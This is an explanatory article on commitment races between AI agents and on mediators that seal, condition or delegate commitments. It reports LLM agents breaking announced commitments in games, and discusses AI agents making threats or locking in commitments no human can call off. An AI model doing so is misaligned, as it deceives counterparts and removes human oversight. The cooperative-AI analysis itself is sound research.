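# Mediators as a remedy for commitment races among advanced AI agents

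## Commitment races and what a mediator might change

A commitment race is a bargaining conflict in which each side gains by locking itself into a demand before it learns what the other side has locked in. If one side commits first and the other finds out in time, the other must settle for what is left. If both commit before either finds out, their demands may add up to more than there is to share, and both lose. The idea dates from 1950s work on wage talks, price haggling and military threats. AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) applied it to future AI agents, software systems that pursue goals and strike deals with little human supervision. One proposed remedy is a mediator, a third party, possibly itself a piece of software, that receives both sides' commitments or acts for both sides under rules they know in advance.

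### Two agents and 100 units

Two AI agents, A and B, have to divide 100 units of something they both want, such as money or computing time. Each can make a high demand of 60 or a low demand of 40. If one asks for 60 and the other for 40, each gets what it asked for. If both ask for 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each. If both ask for 60, the demands clash, the deal falls through and neither agent gets anything. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

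| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A demands 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Each agent's best demand depends on what it expects the other to demand. If the other will ask for 60, the best reply is 40, because 40 is better than nothing. If the other will ask for 40, the best reply is 60, because 60 is better than 50.

Now suppose A can lock its demand. It hands the negotiation to a program that will ask for 60 whatever happens and that A cannot change, and B can see all this before choosing. B can take 40 or nothing, so B takes 40 and A gets 60. A gets the larger share because it gave up its freedom to settle for less. If B had instead locked a demand for 60 and shown it to A, B would have gotten the 60.

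If both agents can do this and each learns of the other's lock only afterwards, both may lock 60 and get 0. This can happen even when both reason well. Suppose A can't see what B has done and puts the chance that B has locked a high demand at *p*. Locking high gives A an expected 60(1 − *p*), while demanding low gives 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 50 − 10*p*. Locking high is therefore better whenever *p* is below one in five. At one in ten, it is worth 54 against 49. If each agent puts the other's chance of locking high below one in five, both will lock high and get 0, each having misjudged the other.

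DiGiovanni (2026) describes a near-identical case in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems.) Two AIs can each lock a successor agent into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. It takes time for one AI to verify the other's lock, and both may lock in the meantime.

### Commitment and credibility

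A's lock is a commitment, a step that binds an agent to a future action, or rules actions out, so that it cannot later change its mind. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that such a step can be useful because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so has no reason to believe a claimed limit of $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

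Schelling also noted that the seller can try to undo this by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. The bet binds the buyer only as long as the third party is hard to reach or hard to buy off. Designers of mediators should account for this, since a mediator that can release commitments is in the same position as the third party.

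In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling traced the idea to graduate school and to reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though not the book itself. He then drew his examples from five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Roger Myerson (2009) quotes the leading game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who credited Schelling as the first to show how much depends on being able to commit firmly.

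A commitment works only if it is credible, meaning that the other side can verify it and has reason to believe its maker will carry it out. If A locks 60 and B can't see the lock, or sees it and takes it for a bluff, B may ask for 60 as well, and A has given up its flexibility for nothing. Current AI agents don't always keep the commitments they announce. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often agents built on language models broke their commitments over ten rounds of various games, with every player in a game running on the same model. Agents running on Llama broke them 98.6 percent of the time on average in the El Farol game, where each player wants to go to a bar only if few others go, but 10.1 percent of the time in a game about overusing a shared resource. Agents running on Claude broke every commitment in the first round of a public goods game and 8 percent in the last. Because these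 rates vary so much between games and rounds, B would learn little from hearing A announce a demand of 60, and would want to inspect whatever holds A to it.

The first-mover advantage is the extra share an agent gets because the other learns of its commitment and gives way. In the example, the first mover gets 10 units more than it would from an even split, and 20 more than if it had given way itself.

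### Commitments that depend on each other

A's locked 60 is an unconditional commitment. A conditional commitment depends on what the other side has committed to. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that no one-sided unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game, because if one player promises to cooperate regardless, the other still does better by defecting. A conditional commitment can lead there, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). If one player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other now prefers to cooperate too.

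Formally, a conditional commitment is a function from the other agents' commitments to one's own action. In the division example, A might commit to "40 if B demands 40, otherwise 60", and B might commit to the mirror image. These rules don't settle the outcome, because they are satisfied equally well if both agents demand 40 or both demand 60. Since each rule refers to the other, something has to read them together and choose between the two outcomes. The agents must also be able to read each other's rules. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, this can mean revealing one's strategy or even one's source code, which may be impractical.

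A simpler idea is for each agent to lock 60 with an escape clause, under which it drops to 40 if it verifies that the other has also locked 60. DiGiovanni explains why an agent might refuse the clause. If B knows that A will back down from a clash, B has an incentive to lock 60 without the clause and collect the 60. A can foresee this, so it keeps its own lock unconditional. Both agents would benefit if both adopted the clause, but an agent that adopts it alone loses 20 units.

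### Why AI agents might race

Kokotajlo's essay is about agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten another if it expects the other to yield without retaliating. It will also yield to a credible threat, because yielding is then the better of its remaining options. Kokotajlo calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards". Together the two traits produce the race, since B's readiness to take 40 from a locked opponent gives A a reason to lock. Reputation usually holds this in check, because an agent that yields once invites more threats. Kokotajlo expects the check to fail where the stakes are high enough or reputation counts for little.

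Whether an agent moves first in a commitment race depends on what each agent has learned by the time it chooses, and the clock is only a rough guide to that. Suppose A locks in a demand for 60 on Monday and B, who has heard nothing, locks in 60 on Tuesday. A committed earlier but gets no benefit from it. Now suppose B can predict on Sunday, by studying how A works, that A is going to lock in 60. If B has not yet committed, it faces A's demand before A has made it. Schelling described a similar case in which two bargainers write to each other. Each offer binds its sender on signature but reaches the other only on delivery, so both may already have signed. The advantage can go to whoever is known to be unreachable, because no message can arrive in time to talk that person out of committing. A mediator therefore has to control what each agent knows about the other at the moment of committing,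 which it would not do by timestamping commitments and honouring the earlier one.

The pressure to be first in this sense also pushes agents to commit while ignorant. As a group, they would do better to learn about the world and one another before binding themselves, but each does better individually by binding itself early, so they may make commitments before they have thought very hard. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but with slightly different notions of bullying and so, in effect, clashing ideas of fairness. Years later they meet and become locked into war.

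People manage to avoid most of this, and one reason is that people are bad at committing. Schelling remarked in 1956 that there is no simple, universal way for persons or nations to bind themselves, and invented a society that has one: whoever adds "cross my heart" to an offer can never go back on it. In that society, when each side knows the other's limits, bargaining is over as soon as someone makes a firm offer. Kokotajlo gives several reasons to think advanced AI agents would live in something closer to the cross-my-heart society than people do:

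- An AI agent could take on a drastic lifelong commitment by altering its own code, where a person would need some shattering experience.
- Others would find such a commitment easier to believe.
- Some AI agents may be harder to retaliate against than people are, which makes threats cheaper.
- Reputation may restrain them less, partly because their threats can be more devastating and partly because they may not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness.

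The essay adds that brutal threats and costly fights already occur among people, especially where no authority stands over them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds a reason that concerns the people deploying the agents. A threat may be credible only to the extent that no human can call it off, so anyone who wants to be believed has an incentive to hand the decision to a machine. The Soviet Union did this with nuclear retaliation. It built the Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a launch even if an attack incapacitated its leaders, and once triggered, the system would have left little chance to override it.

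The strength of this argument is uncertain. Kokotajlo labelled the essay's claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", and some critics think capable agents would refuse to reward others for committing early. The broken promises in *When Agents Lie* also suggest that present-day agents cannot reliably bind themselves just by making a promise. But an agent can use an external commitment device. DiGiovanni mentions deploying a subagent that must follow instructions others can audit, which does not require modifying the original agent.

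### What a mediator could do

In Schelling (1980), *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book first published in 1960, a mediator is above all someone who controls what the parties can tell each other. A mediator can compare two offers and announce whether they are compatible without revealing either, a service that Schelling thought a computing machine could perform. If the parties irrevocably hand over authority, the mediator becomes an arbitrator and decides for them. For AI agents in a commitment race, a mediator could do three things:

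1. Open both commitments at the same moment. Each agent hands over a sealed submission, a commitment the other cannot read until the mediator opens them all. A can no longer show B a locked 60 while B is still choosing.
2. Make each commitment depend on the other. A's commitment to demand 40 takes effect only if B's does, so neither agent risks asking for 40 while the other takes 60.
3. Act for both sides. Under delegation, each agent lets the mediator choose its action by published rules. The mediator might enter 40 for each of them, and each would get 50.

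Sealed submission alone does not resolve the clash, because both agents can still demand 60. DiGiovanni describes two agents that send their negotiating programs to a central server at the same time. One asks for 50 percent and the other for 80, and as a result one of them sets off a doomsday device. A mediator therefore also needs a settlement rule, which fixes in advance what happens when demands clash. Without one, two demands of 60 would give each agent the conflict payoff, which is 0 in the example.

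A mediator might remove the advantage of moving first for commitments made through it. But A could still lock in a demand for 60 elsewhere and show B the lock before either submits anything to the mediator. B would then be back to choosing between 40 and nothing, however well the mediator works.

Some agents may not agree to use a mediator. An agent that is sure of locking first and being seen expects 60 units, but a mediator that splits evenly offers it only 50. An agent that expects to come second gains 10 units from the same mediator and will be eager to use it. Even two agents that both want a mediator may want different ones, and each may try to bind itself to the rules that suit it before the other does. This creates a meta-level race over whether to use a mediator, which one, and under which rules.

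## Checking that there is a race to stop

A mediator that controls when commitments take effect can do little in a dispute where neither side gains by committing early. Agents also fight or fail to cooperate for several reasons that call for other remedies, so a designer should first check that the dispute is a commitment race.

### Three conditions

Two agents are in a commitment race if all of these hold:

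1. An early lock pays. If A locks a high demand and B learns of it in time, A gets more than it would have if neither had locked. In the 100-unit example it gets 60 instead of 50.
2. The other side would rather give way than clash. B prefers the 40 that A leaves it to the conflict payoff of 0.
3. Each agent can lock before it can verify whether the other has locked.

The second condition limits how much an agent can gain by locking in a demand. If B could get 45 from a clash, it would reject the 40 left over when A locks in a demand for 60, and A could gain only by locking in a demand below 55. If B could get 50 or more from a clash, A would gain nothing by locking in.

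The third condition causes the waste. If every lock became visible at once, whichever agent locked first would get 60 and the other would get 40, which might be unfair but would waste nothing. Demands clash when both agents lock before either learns that the other has. A designer should therefore estimate how long an agent needs to bind itself and how long the other needs to verify it. If binding takes a week and verifying takes a minute, a clash is unlikely. If an agent can bind itself in a second by deploying a subagent, and auditing that subagent takes a day, both agents have a day to lock 60.

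### Disputes that are not races

The Prisoner's Dilemma fails the first condition. Suppose A and B share a computing cluster that both should help maintain. If both do their part, each gets 50. If neither does, each gets 20. If only one does, that agent gets 0 and the free-rider gets 60. If A locks in free-riding before B decides, B will free-ride too, because 20 beats 0, and both get the same 20 they would have got without the lock. If A locks in doing its part, B will free-ride and A will get 0. A therefore gains nothing by going first. A conditional commitment can solve the problem because both agents prefer 50 each to 20 each, whereas in a commitment race they disagree about which outcome to aim for.

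Political scientists have sorted disputes between states in a similar way. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* describes a school of thought which holds that trade, finance, arms control and the environment may have different strategic structures, and that these structures strongly affect whether states can cooperate. One dispute can also involve both kinds of problem. For example, A and B may need to stop each other from free-riding on the cluster and also agree on who does how much of the maintenance.

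Private information causes a different kind of conflict. Fighting is costly, so there is usually some deal that both sides would have preferred to the fight. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, credits James Fearon's 1995 work with asking why bargaining still breaks down, and groups the answers into informational problems and commitment problems. In an informational problem, B might know that it would get 45 from a fight while A thinks B would get almost nothing. A asks for 60, B refuses and they fight, although neither has locked a demand. If B could prove its strength, A would ask for less, so the remedy is a way to disclose information that the other side can check. Disclosing strength and preferences isn't enough in a commitment race. A and B can both know the whole payoff table and still both lock 60, because neither knows the other's commitment.

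Powell's second category, commitment problems, can mislead readers familiar with commitment races. In the study of war, the term usually means that a side can't bind itself. For example, a country whose power is growing can't credibly promise not to press for more later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Agents in a commitment race have the opposite problem, because they can bind themselves too easily.

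### Why bargainers lock demands that clash

Vincent Crawford built the first formal model of bargaining by commitment in 1982. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) presents a slightly simplified version. Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, the bargaining ends. If they clash, each bargainer privately learns what it would cost to back down. With probability *q*, the cost is more than the whole prize, so the bargainer won't back down. Otherwise the cost is zero, and the bargainer can accept what the other's demand leaves. If both stick to their demands, both get nothing.

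Suppose there are 100 units to divide, the chance *q* that an agent is stuck with its demand is one in four, and B asks for 50. If A asks for 90 and turns out to be free, it can fall back on the 50 that B left, so it loses nothing by asking for more. If A turns out to be stuck, it gets 90 whenever B is free and gives way, which happens three times in four. That is worth 67.5 on average, compared with 50 for an even split. Asking for more than half can be worthwhile as long as *q* is below one half, because a stuck A can get at most 100, and only when B is free. B can reason in the same way, so both ask for too much.

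Dutta proves that when *q* is below 50 percent, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing only its own) carries some chance of a clash. For any *q*, there is also an equilibrium in which the chance of a clash is *q*², which is 6.25 percent when *q* is 25 percent and 81 percent when *q* is 90 percent.

In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen dropped the private information and found more conflict. In their model, each bargainer can try to commit at a small cost, and each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability *q*. Both end up demanding everything, and they clash with probability *q*². If attempts never fail, there are three possible outcomes: the first bargainer takes everything, the second does, or conflict is highly likely.

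Dutta traces this result to the assumption that *q* stays the same whatever a bargainer demands, so that asking for 100 is no riskier than asking for 60. In Dutta's own model, the cost of backing down can be anything from zero to more than the prize, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to stick. A greedy demand then backfires, because a bargainer left with only 5 units has little reason to bear even a small cost to accept them. Clashes disappear if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough. Dutta's example of costs becoming known is a dispute in India between the activist Anna Hazare and the government over an anti-corruption bill. After the two sides made incompatible demands, rallies and opinion polls showed how much support Hazare would lose by giving in, and the government backed down.

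Software locks are probably more like Ellingsen and Miettinen's devices than like public opinion, because code that can hold an agent to a demand for 60 can hold it to a demand for 90 just as firmly.

A designer should also ask whether the agents can bargain again after a clash. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models impatient bargainers for whom a clash ends only the current round, and who make new demands in the next. The penalty for backing down grows with the size of the concession. If the two can also renegotiate any plan that both want to change, they agree immediately. The danger is greatest when a clash is final, as with a lock that triggers something irreversible.

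### Choosing when to move

In these models the bargainers make their demands at the same time. In a 1990 paper, economists Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky studied two competing firms that choose when to move. Each firm decides how much to produce and in which of two periods to produce it. Leading is an advantage because a firm that sees its rival produce a lot does best to produce less.

Hamilton and Slutsky considered two sets of rules. Under one, the firms first bind themselves to a period and announce it, then produce in that order. In theory both choose the first period. Under the other, a firm can move early only by choosing its quantity, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. If it waits, it sees what the rival did. This version is closer to a commitment race, because moving early benefits a firm if its rival waits and hurts it if the rival also moves early. There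 are three equilibria without randomisation. In two of them one firm leads and the other follows, and in the third both move early. Only the two with a leader remain if firms avoid strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

The theory predicts that one firm will lead and the other will follow, which would avoid a clash, but it doesn't predict which firm will lead, and each wants to. Subjects in laboratory experiments have not sorted themselves into these roles either. Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, ran the second version and found leader-follower outcomes to be extremely rare. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, ran the version with announced periods, and a substantial proportion of subjects chose to move late, contrary to the theory.

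People also make more moderate commitments than theorists expect. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of players divided 12 euros. One player proposed a split and the other could reject it, which left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In one treatment, the responder could first commit, visibly and irrevocably, to reject anything below a chosen amount. A self-interested responder should demand 10 euros, since the proposer could then get no more than 2. Most demanded about half the money or a little more. In another treatment, both players could commit at the same time, and both tended to choose an even split. By the late rounds, pairs in both treatments lost almost no money, whereas pairs who couldn't make commitments kept losing money to rejections. So a dispute can end peacefully even when committing to a high demand could bring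 a large reward, at least if the players have similar ideas about fairness.

### Whether competent agents would race

Some critics expect capable AI agents to avoid commitment races by design. Replying to Kokotajlo's essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that races occur only among agents that respond foolishly to someone else's commitment. He proposed that an agent accept an unfair demand just rarely enough that the other agent loses by making it. If B thinks 50 is fair and A demands 60, B accepts with a probability slightly under 5/6. A then earns slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 on average, so it would have done better to ask for 50. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help A, because B's answer depends on the size of the demand, not its timing.

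More generally, B accepts a demand of *d* with a probability just under 50/*d*. The refusals cost B something too, as the table shows.

| A's demand | Chance that B accepts (just under) | B's average payoff | B's payoff if it always gives way | Share of demanders B must deter to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 33.3 | 40 | 40% |
| 70 | 71% | 21.4 | 30 | 30% |
| 80 | 63% | 12.5 | 20 | 20% |
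| 90 | 56% | 5.6 | 10 | 10% |

The last column compares B with an agent that always gives way and so always faces the high demand. Suppose a share *s* of the agents who would demand 60 foresee the refusals and ask for 50 instead. B then gets 50*s* + 33.3(1 − *s*) on average, which exceeds the 40 from giving way once *s* is above 40 percent. B needs to deter fewer agents when the demands are larger, because giving way is worth less.

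The policy relies on agents sharing an idea of fairness. Suppose A sincerely believes that 60 is its fair share and 40 is B's. A will then treat a request from B for 50 as greedy, and accept it less than four times in five. Two agents that disagree in this way would keep punishing each other, even if both followed the policy faithfully. Something like this happens among people. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, summarises experiments by Alvin Roth and collaborators, in which pairs had to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets before a deadline or get nothing. Each ticket gave a one percent chance of a prize, worth $5 to one player and $20 to the other. When each player knew only their own prize, almost all pairs split the tickets evenly. When both knew both prizes, they could regard either equal chances of winning or equal expected winnings as fair, and the latter would give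 80 tickets to the player with the smaller prize. Agreements then averaged about halfway between the two divisions and varied much more. Between 8 and 33 percent of bargains failed, depending on the conditions, and failures were especially common when both players knew enough to apply more than one idea of fairness.

Selection could lead agents to share a norm. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen 1995), evolution favours agents that accept half or more and reject anything less, as long as the size of the prize is certain. In noisier settings, more flexible agents tend to survive too, and their flexibility encourages greedy demands.

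Refusal also deters only a demander who foresees it. If A locked in a demand for 60 without considering how B would respond, B's refusal destroys the deal without having influenced A's choice. DiGiovanni made this objection in 2023. B fixes its policy without regard to A's so that A can't exploit it, and A may have fixed its demand without regard to B's policy for the same reason. B therefore can't be sure that A will adjust. Kokotajlo agreed that agents reasoning as Yudkowsky recommends would probably handle these cases well, but was not confident that the AI systems people build will reason that way. Those systems might follow a standard theory of rational choice, or pick up bad bargaining habits early on. Yudkowsky has said that the refusal policy illustrates properties a solution should have, and that he doesn't know how to resolve an underlying problem.

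In *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), Knight Lee questioned whether agents need to hurry to commit. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.) Lee imagines agents that verify each other's commitments by simulating each other. Such an agent must commit only before it simulates the other and before its own thinking becomes too vast for the other to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, so it can deliberately put off simulating the other, take as long as it likes to settle on a demand, and lock it in first.

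Lee also thought that such agents could limit the losses from small clashes. Suppose each locks in a demand for 51 percent. Each also commits to destroy enough of the other's share to bring it down to 49 percent, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If each ends up with *x* percent, then *x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*), so *x* = 47. Each loses three percentage points compared with an even split, so most of the prize survives.

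By 13 April 2025 Lee was less sure that this works and put the chance at 75 percent. An agent might accidentally imagine the other agent accurately enough to be swayed before committing. Kokotajlo had raised a related worry in *The Commitment Races problem*, that if others observe an agent's thoughts and act on them, the agent cannot bluff and is always under pressure to commit early.

Three days later Lee reported a potentially fatal flaw in the scheme. Lee calls an agent that nobody can bargain with "a rock with an ultimatum". Suppose B commits to a fair demand, except that it yields to any agent that became a rock without knowing B would make this exception. The exception seems harmless to B. It avoids clashes with such rocks and gives nobody a reason to become one, since it doesn't apply to agents that knew about it. But if many agents add the exception, an agent that commits to an extreme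 demand without knowing about it will do well, and the race returns. Lee now claims only that the scheme might stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

Another supposed cure is updatelessness, which means following the policy that would have looked best before learning the other agent's move. An updateless agent has less reason to rush into a commitment, because it can work out later what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to. This could prevent careless commitments that overlook some obvious possibility. Early AI systems might still adopt an updateless policy while unaware of possibilities that matter. *Open-minded updatelessness* addresses this danger by having agents revise their starting beliefs and reconsider their plans when they become aware of something new.

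Neither version determines who gets 60. Two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are in effect choosing at the same time. Each will demand 60 if its starting beliefs put the chance of the other doing so below one in five. Those beliefs may be wrong, and the two agents may not share them. An updateless agent also has to convince the other that it is updateless. If it can't, the other may lock in a demand for 60, expecting the first to give way, and the first will refuse.

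DiGiovanni's broader answer is that skill at other problems doesn't imply skill at bargaining. An agent can get better at engineering, or at cooperating when everyone agrees on the best outcome, by finding methods that work. But the best bargaining method depends on whom the agent meets, so agents with different histories may learn different methods, each sensible given its past opponents. Both sides may also regret a clash afterwards even if neither bet badly beforehand. DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. The greater worry is that AI agents may have to bargain over very large stakes before they are especially good at it, and that their builders may by then have locked in some of their commitments.

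## Opening sealed commitments at the same moment

The simplest mediator hides each agent's commitment until it has both. Suppose A and B are again dividing 100 units, and each can demand 60 or 40. The procedure has four steps:

1. The mediator publishes a deadline, the demands it will accept, and what it will do if an agent submits nothing.
2. Each agent hands over a sealed submission, which the other agent can't read.
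3. At the deadline, the mediator stops accepting submissions and changes.
4. The mediator opens both submissions together, and each agent has to act on its own.

B then never sees a locked demand for 60 while it is still choosing. A gains nothing by submitting on Monday rather than Friday, so both agents can use the time to think. This works only if neither agent can learn the other's demand early, change its own demand late, or profit by refusing to open it.

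### Trusted servers and published hashes

In the trusted-server version, each agent sends its demand over an encrypted connection to a server that the mediator runs. The server already holds both demands at the deadline, so neither agent can back out by staying silent. But whoever runs the server can read the first demand before the second arrives. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. The operators who put users' transactions in order see them first, and can profit by inserting their own transactions just before or after. Splitting the server's work among several operators, so that none of them can read a submission alone, is a partial remedy. A later section covers ways to keep a mediator honest.

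The cryptographic version, commit-reveal, uses a hash function, which turns any input into a short string. Nobody can feasibly recover the input from the string or find two inputs that give the same string. A joins its demand of 60 to a long random number, called a salt, and publishes the hash of the result. B does the same with its own demand and salt. Once both hashes are public, each agent reveals its demand and salt, and anyone can recompute the hashes. The mediator rejects any reveal that doesn't match the published hash.

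Without the salt, B could hash the only two possible demands, "60" and "40", and see which result matched A's. *Verifiable Homomorphic Linear Combinations in Multi-Instance Time-Lock Puzzles* (2024) describes this scheme and names its two main properties, hiding and binding. Binding means that the sender can't feasibly open the hash to a different message later. Each agent should also include its identity in the hash, as the protocol in *Commitment Against Front Running Attacks* (2023) does with the sender's address, so that no agent can submit a copy of another's hash as its own.

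### The agent that never reveals

A hash stops an agent from changing its demand but doesn't make the agent reveal it. Suppose the mediator treats silence as a withdrawal and lets the silent agent take whatever is left. B commits to a demand of 60 and waits for A to reveal first. If A reveals 40, B reveals its demand and gets 60. If A reveals 60, B stays silent and gets 40. B does as well as if it had read A's demand before choosing. A can do the same, so both agents will try to reveal last.

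Online auctions have the same problem. Tyagi, Arun and colleagues point out in *Riggs* that a cheating bidder can watch the other bids open and then abandon its own. Zhang et al. describe bidders who submit several sealed bids and reveal only the lowest one that wins. A mediator should therefore accept only one submission per agent, so it must be able to tell whether two submissions come from subagents of the same agent.

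B can also exploit a rule that counts silence as a demand of 60, by locking in 40 and waiting. If A reveals 60, B reveals 40 and gets 40. If A reveals 40, B stays silent and gets 60. If the mediator controls the 100 units, a better rule is to give a silent agent nothing. If it doesn't, it can ask for a deposit. *Modeling Bitcoin Contracts by Timed Automata* (2014) describes a scheme in which an agent loses its deposit if it hasn't opened its commitment by a deadline. In the example, the deposit would have to exceed 40 units, because B could get 40 by staying silent when revealing its demand would cause a clash and leave it with 0.

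Both rules also punish agents that fail to open their commitments through no fault of their own. Tyagi and colleagues mention two causes, unreliable networks and rivals who block a bidder's reveal. If B loses everything by failing to open while A keeps its 60, A has good reason to cut B's connection once it has committed to 60.

Their alternative is a timed commitment, which anyone can open without its maker's help, but only by doing a long calculation whose steps must run one after another. If B stays silent, the mediator does the calculation and opens B's demand. The calculation must take longer than the submission period, or B could use it to read A's demand before submitting. In Tyagi and colleagues' implementation, making a sealed bid took 71 milliseconds and checking it on a blockchain cost about $134.

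| Design | Who might read a demand early | What happens if an agent won't open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server | Whoever runs the server | The server opens the demand anyway |
| Hash and salt | Nobody, unless its maker shows it | The agent must pay a penalty, or silence will be profitable |
| Timed commitment | Anyone who can do the calculation fast enough | The mediator does the calculation and opens it |

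### What the agents still have to guess

Even with perfect seals, A and B can both demand 60, because neither knows the other's commitment when making its own. Each now has to guess what the other will demand rather than race to commit first.

With demands of 60 and 40, as before, A does equally well with either if B demands 60 with probability 0.2. If each agent demands 60 with that probability, neither can gain by doing anything else. This is called a mixed equilibrium because the agents randomise. Both demand 40 in 64 percent of cases, exactly one demands 60 in 32 percent, and both demand 60 and clash in 4 percent. Each agent gets 48 units on average.

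Suppose each agent can demand 80 or 20, and two agents that both demand 20 still get 50 each. If the other agent demands 80 with probability *p*, demanding 80 is worth 80(1 − *p*), and demanding 20 is worth 20*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 50 − 30*p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.6. The demands then clash 36 percent of the time, and each agent expects only 32.

For any high demand *h*, the equilibrium probability is (*h* − 50)/50.

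| High and low demands | Chance that each agent demands high | Chance of a clash | Each agent's expected payoff | Payoff from giving way to a visible lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 20% | 4% | 48 | 40 |
| 70 and 30 | 40% | 16% | 42 | 30 |
| 80 and 20 | 60% | 36% | 32 | 20 |
| 90 and 10 | 80% | 64% | 18 | 10 |

An agent that would have come second in the race does better with sealing in every row. But sealing doesn't always raise the two agents' combined payoff. They share all 100 units whenever they avoid a clash, so their average payoff is 50 times the chance of avoiding one. If, without the mediator, both would lock in 80 before seeing the other's commitment only 10 percent of the time, the open race would waste less than sealed submission does. A designer should therefore compare the clash rates with and without the mediator. The mediator can also reduce waste by refusing extreme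 demands, since agents waste far less when choosing between 60 and 40 than between 80 and 20.

There are also two lopsided equilibria, in which one agent always demands 60 and the other always demands 40. If both agents expect A to demand 60, B will demand 40 without seeing A's commitment. A reputation for toughness can therefore get A the larger share even if the seals are perfect.

Agents may also do worse than the mixed equilibrium, because nothing ensures that they guess correctly. If each thinks the other is unlikely to demand high, both will demand high and clash. If neither knows what the other will do and each puts the chance of a high demand at one half, the result depends on the stakes. When the possible demands are 60 and 40, both demand 40 and get 50 each. When they are 80 and 20, each expects 40 from demanding 80 and 35 from demanding 20, so both demand 80 and get nothing. Wrong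 guesses can also help, since two agents that overestimate the risk of a clash will both give way.

In *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, Knight Lee expects superintelligent agents to guess well, because each would allow for the other's biases as well as its own. Evidence from current models only modestly supports this. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In games where each player demands a share of a prize, Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 percent, while OpenAI's newest models asked for more. When models from different developers met, demands mostly fell between 32 and 51 percent, so they would rarely clash but could leave part of the prize unclaimed.

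Such habits can be hard to predict from one version to the next. Affonso found that OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and GPT-5 Mini only 6.3 percent. How often a model cooperated also didn't predict how much it would demand, so B can't safely infer A's demand from A's cooperation elsewhere.

Copies of the same model can struggle to coordinate when they need to choose different actions. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-shot games against copies of themselves. They told each model that its counterpart was the same model, but did not let the copies communicate. A score of −1 meant the worst joint outcome, 0 the equilibrium and 1 the best joint outcome. In Chicken, where each player wants to hold firm but both lose badly if neither gives way, most models scored near 0, though the two strongest,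 Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. In games where the copies had to choose different actions, several smaller models scored below −0.5. Sinishaw and colleagues' explanation is that copies with the same information tend to make the same choice, and have no outside signal to tell them apart.

### Adding a coin flip

The mediator can provide that signal. Before the deadline, it publicly flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it recommends that A demand 60 and B demand 40, and if tails, the reverse. The agents still choose their own demands.

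Suppose the coin lands heads and each agent expects the other to follow it. A's best reply to B's demand of 40 is 60, and B's best reply to A's demand of 60 is 40, so neither gains by ignoring the coin. The demands never clash, and before the flip each agent has an even chance of getting 60 or 40, for an expected 50. If the demands are 80 and 20 instead, each agent still expects 50, compared with 32 in the mixed equilibrium.

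This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the economist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), Aumann defines it as an arrangement in which chance picks a combination of actions and suggests to each player its own part, and no player can gain by deviating if the others obey. Randomising between ordinary equilibria always meets this condition. Aumann also shows that a coin fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player told to cooperate always does better by defecting. The coin works in a commitment race because the agent that loses the flip would rather give way than clash.

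The agents also have to trust each other to follow the coin. If the demands are 60 and 40, the winner should demand 60 rather than 40 only if it thinks there is at least an 80 percent chance that the loser will give way. The loser should give way if it thinks there is at least a 20 percent chance that the winner will demand 60. If the demands are 80 and 20, these thresholds are 40 percent for the winner and 60 percent for the loser.

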